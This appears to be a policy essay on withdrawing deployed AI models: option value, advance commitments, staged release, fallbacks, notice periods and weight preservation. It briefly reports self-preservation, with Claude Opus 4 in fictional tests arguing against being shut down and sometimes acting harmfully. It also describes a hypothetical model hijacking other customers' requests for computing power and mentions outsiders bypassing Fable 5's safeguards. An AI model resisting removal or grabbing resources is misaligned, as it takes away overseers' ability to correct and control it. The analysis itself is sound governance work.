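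### An option that nobody uses

All these calculations assume that the developer withdraws the model whenever it should. If it wouldn't, the option to withdraw is worth nothing, and at C = 20 the value of full release falls from 11 to 5, the same as if withdrawal were impossible. Tewari cites a related caution from management research that a series of decisions counts as an option only if its holder has a credible right and a real decision to make later.

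Acemoglu and Lensman set this problem aside by assuming that companies bear enough of the damage to stop using the technology when they can. Otherwise, they note, some companies would keep using it after a disaster even if they could stop. If a developer in the example earned the full benefit of 10 but bore only a fifth of the damage of 50, it would break even by keeping the harmful model. Any cost of withdrawal would then lead it to keep the model.

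The chance that a developer will withdraw a harmful model therefore matters as much as the cost of withdrawing it. If that chance is *w*, full release is worth 5 + 6*w* at C = 20. The trial is worth 6.8 + 0.6*w*, if the developer does not expand a model it knows to be harmful. Full release is better only if *w* is above one third.

The trial depends less on the developer's resolve because most of its protection comes from not expanding. A company that is unwilling to cut off the trial's users may still manage not to add nine times as many, since those people don't yet have access to lose. But if commercial pressure leads it to expand anyway, the trial is worth 1 + 7 − 12 = −4, which is worse than not releasing the model.

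Outsiders can't observe *w* directly, and past behaviour gives mixed evidence about it. OpenAI reversed an update that made GPT-4o flatter users within four days, but later kept the model available for six months after users protested.

### Promises made in advance

A developer can try to raise *w* by deciding before release what evidence would make it withdraw the model, when it has no customers to disappoint and no revenue from the model to protect. After release, it has to decide only whether the evidence meets that condition, which makes it harder to find excuses for keeping the model available.

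A strict promise will sometimes force a developer to withdraw a harmless model. At C = 20, each false alarm forgoes 10 in benefit and incurs 20 in withdrawal costs. If this happens to one harmless model in ten, the average loss is 0.7 × 0.1 × 30 = 2.1, and full release is worth 8.9, still much more than the 5 it is worth to a developer that never withdraws. The promise stops being worthwhile when more than about 29% of harmless models set off a false alarm, or at a somewhat higher rate if the developer can restore the model quickly.

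In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with a "High" capability for serious harm until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. The promise took effect in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had critical hacking abilities, so it expanded its testing, slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

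That is evidence that a written commitment can change what a company does, even when the danger is only a possibility. But Astra had no public users yet, so the company was giving up future sales and nobody was losing a tool. The case doesn't show that OpenAI would keep a similar promise about a model that millions of people relied on. OpenAI's leaders can also reject the advice of the internal group that oversees the framework, although a board committee supervises them. So the leaders decide whether the condition has been met, and they are among those with the most to lose if it has.

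A promise is stronger if the developer loses something by breaking it. The developer could give customers a contractual right to compensation, or let an outside body decide. Legal liability has a similar effect. Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting a technology in advance, because companies then take possible harm into account from the start. Liability works less well for disasters too large for the company to pay for.

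Competition weakens such promises even before release. If a developer waits for test results, a rival may release a similar model first, exposing the public to the same risk and taking the cautious developer's sales. OpenAI expects advanced hacking capabilities to spread quickly beyond a few American laboratories, which would limit what one company's delay can achieve.

Withdrawing a released model also prevents less harm if users can switch to a rival's. If those who switched still suffered half of the 40, withdrawal would be worthwhile only if C were below 20. Both companies can honestly use this argument to keep a harmful model on the market, even though withdrawing both models together would prevent the whole harm.

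Companies could avoid this by agreeing on the same conditions for withdrawal, or a government could impose them on every company. A law makes it harder for one company to gain by breaking its word, but officials must then be willing to enforce it. Congress set ByteDance a deadline for selling TikTok, and the president suspended enforcement the day after the deadline passed.

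## How can a release be staged and designed so that it can be undone?

A developer is more likely to withdraw a harmful model if it planned for withdrawal before the release. It can expand access in stages, so that few people depend on the model when the first problems appear, and design the product so that removing the model disrupts fewer users. AI companies have released models in stages since 2019, but they have seldom returned to an earlier stage.

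### From GPT-2 to Mythos

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest of its four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published the two middle-sized versions in May and August while outside researchers studied possible misuse. In November it released the largest, having found no strong evidence of harm. By then two computer scientists had already published a copy of similar size. Staging the release gave OpenAI nine months to learn. It could have cancelled the later stages, but it could not have withdrawn the versions already released, because it had published their weights.

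Anthropic staged the release of Mythos by user instead of by model size, and it kept the weights. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. They could use Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026 (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* gives the date as 7 April), and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. It later gave access to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The partners were looking for flaws in their own software, and attackers could not use a later, wider release to exploit the flaws they had repaired.

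In June, Anthropic released the same model in two versions with different safeguards (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Fable 5 passes requests about hacking and most of biology and chemistry, along with suspected distillation attempts, to the older Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and answers some of these requests for approved users. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists that removes the biology safeguards but keeps the hacking ones. Anthropic can therefore give or take away one capability for one group without changing the model. It has since used the same arrangement for versions 5.1 in September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) and 5.2 in November.

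On 30 November Amodei announced measures that also add stages inside the company. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to research more capable successors. The company calls this wait an experiment.

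Internal stages matter because a developer can come to depend on a model the public has never seen. If researchers use a flawed model to write code or training data for its successor, they may pass on the flaw, and switching off the first model would not remove it. In the earlier account's terms, the wait keeps down k, the share of the harm that continues after withdrawal.

A 14-day wait may not be long enough. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, compares it with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept doing it, and also considers it useful as practice. Outsiders found the bypass in Fable 5 in only three days, so two weeks is enough to find some problems,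 but this wait covers research use, not release.

### Widening and going back

Most staged releases have only expanded access. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to more customers within weeks, and Anthropic took Mythos-class models from a few dozen organisations to the public in two months. The November pause delays new launches but leaves Fable 5.2 on sale. A government decided on the largest reversal, the recall in June. When OpenAI reversed a stage by itself, it either paused a trial among a limited group of its staff or restored a version of GPT-4o that users had been using four days earlier.

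Anthropic planned one reduction in access from the start. At launch it included Fable 5 in its subscriptions at no extra charge until 22 June, and said that subscribers would have to pay for their usage from the 23rd. The recall disrupted that timetable, and in July the company set a new cut-off a week after the model's return. Anthropic limited the free access because it was short of computing power, and anyone willing to pay could keep using the model. This is therefore weak evidence about safety withdrawals, but it shows that a company can announce at launch that access will shrink.

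The pause also seems to have done Anthropic little harm with investors. Nolan reports that its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement. Holding a model back takes nothing from existing customers, so investors may react differently if a company removes a product that brings in revenue.

### Cutting off some users and not others

In June 2026 Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it could not tell foreign users from American ones. A provider that has verified its customers in advance can keep serving those on an approved list and cut off the rest. S, L and the lost benefit B stay the same for each person cut off, but far fewer people are cut off.

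The early return of Mythos 5, whose users the government could approve by name, supports this. Anthropic has since set up verification programmes for security teams and life scientists. These programmes also cover the advanced hacking features of cheaper models such as Opus 5.5.

Checks work less well when customers reach the model through another company. O'Brien and colleagues note that a provider may struggle to identify the users of an app built on its model. If a hospital uses AI inside its patient-records software, the provider may see only the software company's account. The software company would need to record which of its customers must not lose the service, and be ready to tell the provider.

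The provider also needs a contract that permits the restriction. Many business contracts guarantee that a service will run for a minimum share of the time. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to include an exception for emergencies, since otherwise they may feel pressure to restore a dangerous model. They also suggest agreeing on refunds in advance, perhaps future credits for individuals and money for businesses that lose income. The contract should bind cloud companies that run the model on the developer's behalf. A clause like this removes one of the provider's reasons to hesitate, but it doesn't reduce S or L. O'Brien and colleagues caution that a customer who has promised to keep a backup may still have a poor one.

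### Something to fall back on

Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without the automatic handover to Opus 4.8. Such a fallback reduces S and lets the developer block a wide range of requests without leaving people with nothing. The evidence for it is better than for most of the other measures, because developers in Hua's study got about as much work merged with Opus 4.8 as with Fable 5. However, Hua measured only coding, and coders have several good substitutes.

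Once Anthropic retires a Claude model, however, any program that calls it gets an error message. Make, a company whose customers build automated workflows, warned in its notice *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still using Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date.

An automatic switch to a substitute would spare customers the failure, but it could cause more harm. The substitute may read a form slightly differently and give a clinic a wrong dose, which the clinic will notice later than it would an error message. It seems better to let each customer name a fallback, test it and decide whether the switch should be automatic. For uses where an interruption could endanger people, O'Brien and colleagues suggest falling back on an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff.

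The fallback might have the same fault as the model it replaces. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a model hijacks other customers' requests to get more computing power for a task. The company shuts it down and refuses to bring back earlier models until it has checked them for the same behaviour. A hospital whose only backup was one of those earlier models would have no backup until the check was finished. O'Brien and colleagues add that in some areas, such as decisions to launch nuclear weapons, keeping AI out may be safer than relying on any fallback.

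Labeling each model version with a date makes a fallback easier to test. The name claude-opus-4-5-20251101, for example, identifies a particular copy of Opus 4.5, so a customer can run it beside its successor and compare the answers before switching. The provider can also return to a fixed copy if an update goes wrong.

A fixed copy removes only part of S, because software depends on more than the model. Anthropic's newer models reject certain values of three settings that used to control how varied the answers were. A company that switches from Opus 4.5 to the recommended replacement, Opus 5.5, may have to change its code as well as the model's name.

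### Notice, and what the companies promise

Notice gives customers time to move, which reduces S, and it probably reduces L by letting them get used to the idea. The terms vary a good deal:

| Provider and service | General terms | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, API | At least 60 days' notice; current models stay for at least a year after launch | Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| OpenAI, API | At least six months' notice for generally available models | GPT-4o: three months |
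| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Set case by case | GPT-4o: 15 days; GPT-5.6: about a month |
| Google, Gemini API (2025) | At least two weeks' notice for preview versions | Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stable version: earliest shutdown a year after release |

The Anthropic figures come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which also lists past retirements. Anthropic gave about six months' notice in the first half of 2025, but every retirement it has announced in 2026 came with 60 to 62 days' notice, so the minimum has become the norm. Amazon's cloud service and part of Google's set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they run, so customers there can't rely on Anthropic's dates.

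OpenAI promises its API customers more notice than Anthropic does before withdrawing a model, but gave them only half the promised notice for GPT-4o. ChatGPT users get the least notice, although they include the people most attached to particular models. OpenAI presumably gives businesses longer because they need time to rewrite software, but a person who talks to a model every evening may have as much trouble adjusting.

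Anthropic's "not sooner than" dates tell customers at launch the minimum time a model will stay available. Haiku 4.5 passed its date in October 2026 and was still in service in December. Announcing a fixed end date at launch might reduce L more, because users would think of the model as borrowed from the start. The mug experiments are consistent with this idea but didn't test it, since no participant had a mug on loan. A provider could test it by giving some new customers a fixed end date and others none, then comparing how many in each group kept a substitute ready and how many objected.

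Long notice suits retirements but not recalls, because it gives customers time to adjust while the model continues to harm other people. If the invented model's harm of 130 were spread evenly over a year, the model would do about 21 of that harm during 60 days' notice (130 × 60/365).

### Deciding and rehearsing in advance

A promise to withdraw a model needs a trigger, a finding that the developer has agreed beforehand to act on. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, if there is clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, the company calls an emergency meeting and decides whether to keep access only for safety-critical users and return everyone else to the previous model. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) applies a similar idea to several companies. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain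 work and notifies the others, which pause related work until all of them meet agreed safety thresholds.

After the recall, Anthropic made a promise of this kind about bypasses. If a bypass is in the most severe class, for instance because attackers are using it to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, the company will start putting temporary defences in place as soon as it confirms the severity. It hasn't specified those defences, so it hasn't committed to switching a model off. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

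Somebody also needs the authority to shut the model down quickly. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord to stop production. O'Brien and colleagues describe how Amazon copied this by letting customer-service staff remove a faulty product from sale. In their scenario about hijacked requests, the head of the night shift shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep. Restoring service can follow a slower procedure. When a volunteer fell ill in some of the Covid-19 vaccine trials, the company paused the trial, an independent board investigated, and regulators reviewed the board's advice before the trial could restart. A quick pause and a slower restart make sense for AI too, because restarting by mistake may do permanent damage, which is worse than losing hours of service to an unnecessary pause.

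Some faults develop too fast for people to meet and decide on a response. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. Automatic limits can help, but one that is too sensitive will interrupt service unnecessarily, and staff who see many false alarms start to ignore them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend making mild responses, such as filtering, easy to trigger and making a shutdown hard to trigger.

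They also want staff to run drills, which can reveal a missing phone number or a customer who ignored the request to arrange a backup. Finding these problems early can reduce both S and the time before the provider acts. Software companies such as GitHub sometimes switch off an old feature for short periods before removing it permanently, so that customers who depend on it find out while they can still get it back. An AI provider could switch off a capability for an hour for customers who agree to take part.

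There is little public evidence about drills at AI companies. Microsoft's chief technology officer said that preparation had reduced red tape when the company had to repair its Bing chatbot in 2023, but executives have an incentive to speak well of their own preparations. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 within five hours of the order, which shows that the company can act quickly but not that its customers were ready.

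### Keeping old models

Some people will still depend on a model after the notice period ends. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but has kept it available to all paying users of its chatbot and to API users who apply. The company says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it will grant access liberally, but it makes no such promise for other models.

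Continued access lowers both S and L for the people who would suffer most. OpenAI's six-month restoration of GPT-4o for subscribers probably had a similar effect. But the cost of keeping models in service rises roughly in proportion to their number, according to Anthropic, so a company can't keep all of them available. Continued access is also a bad solution when the model harms the users who depend on it. For example, a companion chatbot that encourages delusions should not stay available to the people who believe it.

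In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of those it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. This doesn't immediately help users who lose a model, but it makes the withdrawal reversible. A false alarm then does less damage, because a company that withdraws a harmless model can bring it back. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, calls the promise an excellent first step that goes beyond anything he has seen at other laboratories, and says finding practical ways to preserve access is harder.

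Anthropic also hopes that gentler retirements will make models less likely to resist removal, though nobody knows yet whether this will work. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, and it sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour when the scenario left it no other option. A model that resists removal would be a further obstacle to withdrawal, separate from its users' feelings.

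However, preserved weights can be stolen. If a model was withdrawn because it is extremely dangerous, the developer may do better to delete the weights and give up the chance of restoring it.

### Hosting a model before publishing it

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first offer it as a hosted model. If a serious fault appears during that period, the developer can still switch the model off, so k stays low while people are learning the most about it. With GPT-2, by contrast, OpenAI could study each version only after giving up the ability to withdraw it.

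Customers can still copy a hosted model through distillation, so Fable 5 has classifiers to detect it. Anthropic says it has reduced the rate of illicit distillation by more than 90%.

A hosted trial can't show everything people will do with the weights, because its users cannot remove the filters. The developer should therefore pay some testers to fine-tune the model for harmful purposes during the trial. Delay is also a problem for people who need a local copy, such as doctors who are not allowed to send patients' data to an outside company.

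### One feature, one day

Suppose a hosted model has a feature that interprets genetic sequences. Three hundred hospitals use it to read patients' tests, and 100,000 hobbyists use it to study plants or their own ancestry. The provider learns that someone has used the feature to work on a dangerous virus. The provider's rules require it to contain the problem within a day, but a repair will take two weeks.

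The employee on duty closes the suspect account without waiting for a meeting. Within four hours, the provider turns the feature off for everyone except verified hospitals. The hobbyists' requests go to an older model that is worse at genetics, with a message explaining why. Staff call the hospitals, starting with those whose patients would be most at risk, and ask them to change their passwords in case an attacker tries to use their accounts.

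Twenty hospitals are missing from the list because they use the feature through a records company. The records company has until evening to identify them. Any hospitals it can't identify move to the backup they tested in the spring, a specialist program with a human geneticist checking the results. The feature returns for everyone only after outside testers confirm that the repair works.

The following values for those two weeks are invented. If the provider left the feature running for everyone, it would do 80 units of harm. The feature is worth 60 units to the hospitals, and if they lost it suddenly, they would lose another 50 through delayed diagnoses and improvised work. With a tested backup, they would lose 25 in total. The hobbyists would lose 15 if the provider cut them off. If the hospitals kept access, 5% of the harm would continue through stolen accounts.

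| Response | Harm prevented | Losses to users | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the feature on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut everyone off without preparation | 80 | 125 | −45 |
| Cut everyone off, hospitals have a tested backup | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Keep verified hospitals, cut everyone else off | 76 | 15 | 61 |

If an unprepared provider followed its own rule and withdrew the feature, the withdrawal would do more damage than the feature. With preparation, the same decision produces a gain of 61 units. If such an incident has a one in ten chance of happening during the model's life, it is worth spending about 6 units on the list, the contracts and the drills.

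The choice between the last two rows depends on how safe the hospitals' accounts are. If attackers could do more than about 31% of the harm through those accounts (25 ÷ 80), the provider should cut the hospitals off too and rely on the backup. The provider may not know on Monday morning how many accounts are safe, so it needs both measures.

### The costs of easy withdrawal

Identity checks reduce privacy. A hobbyist may have to show a passport to ask about orchids, and a journalist or dissident may have good reasons to stay anonymous. Monitoring, such as Anthropic's 30-day storage of users' data, reduces privacy further. A company could verify only people who want the riskier features or a place on the protected list, and let others stay anonymous on the understanding that they lose access first. Anthropic is also preparing a system that runs its automated monitoring on data stored in the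 customer's own infrastructure, so that it can check for misuse without keeping the data itself, but it would still need to know who the customer is.

Access that a provider can revoke at any time also discourages investment. Suppose a hospital could spend $300,000 building a tool that saves $200,000 a year for two years. If there is more than a 50% chance that the provider will cut off access after the first year, the hospital expects to lose money and won't build the tool. Guaranteed minimum terms and compensation both help.

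But compensation makes withdrawal more expensive for the provider, which may then keep a harmful model running. O'Brien and colleagues mention a possible solution from shipping, where owners pool their largest losses in a mutual insurance club. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, which would cover part of the loss when one of them had to withdraw a model. The fund would need rules against members taking risks at the others' expense. Some loss of investment is also useful, because a hospital that knows it may lose the tool has a reason to maintain its staff's skills, which makes S smaller.

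A developer may test less carefully before release if it believes it can undo any mistake. O'Brien and colleagues worry about this and say it is better to prevent problems than to correct them after release. Good arrangements for withdrawal justify releasing some models earlier, but only those whose harm would stop once access ended.

The most serious objection is that easy withdrawal gives companies and governments power over everyone who relies on the model. The June order took Fable 5 away from Americans as well as foreigners, so influential Americans demanded it back. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality reliably, it could have cut off only foreigners, and the order might have lasted much longer. A government could use the same tools to cut off a newspaper or an opposition party, and a company could use them to cut off a customer that competes with it.

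In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk from AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Like Anthropic in June, he accepts a government power to block dangerous models if it follows a "well-defined administrative process" (quoted by Lifland). Lifland sees many huge problems with such a power but still prefers it to letting companies judge their own risks.

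A defined process could require the government to give its reasons in writing, let the people it cuts off appeal, and make each restriction expire unless somebody renews it. Expiry matters because a restriction becomes the status quo once it is in place. These rules would not restrain a government that ignores its own courts. People who fear such a government have a good reason to keep an open-weight model on their own computers, even if it is less capable.
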